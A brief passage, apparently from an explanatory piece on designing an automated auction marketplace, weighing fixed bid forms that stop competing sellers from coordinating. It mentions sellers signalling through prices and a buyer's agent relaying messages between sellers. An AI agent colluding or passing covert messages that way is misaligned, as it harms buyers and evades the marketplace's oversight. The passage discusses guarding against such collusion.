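Even then, a seller can signal through the price itself, and fixed forms make it harder to negotiate unusual terms. These forms are easiest to justify between competing sellers, who rarely need to talk to each other during an auction. The marketplace could limit them to typed bids and still let each one discuss the files with the buyer in ordinary language, but it would then have to watch for a buyer's agent that passed messages between the sellers.
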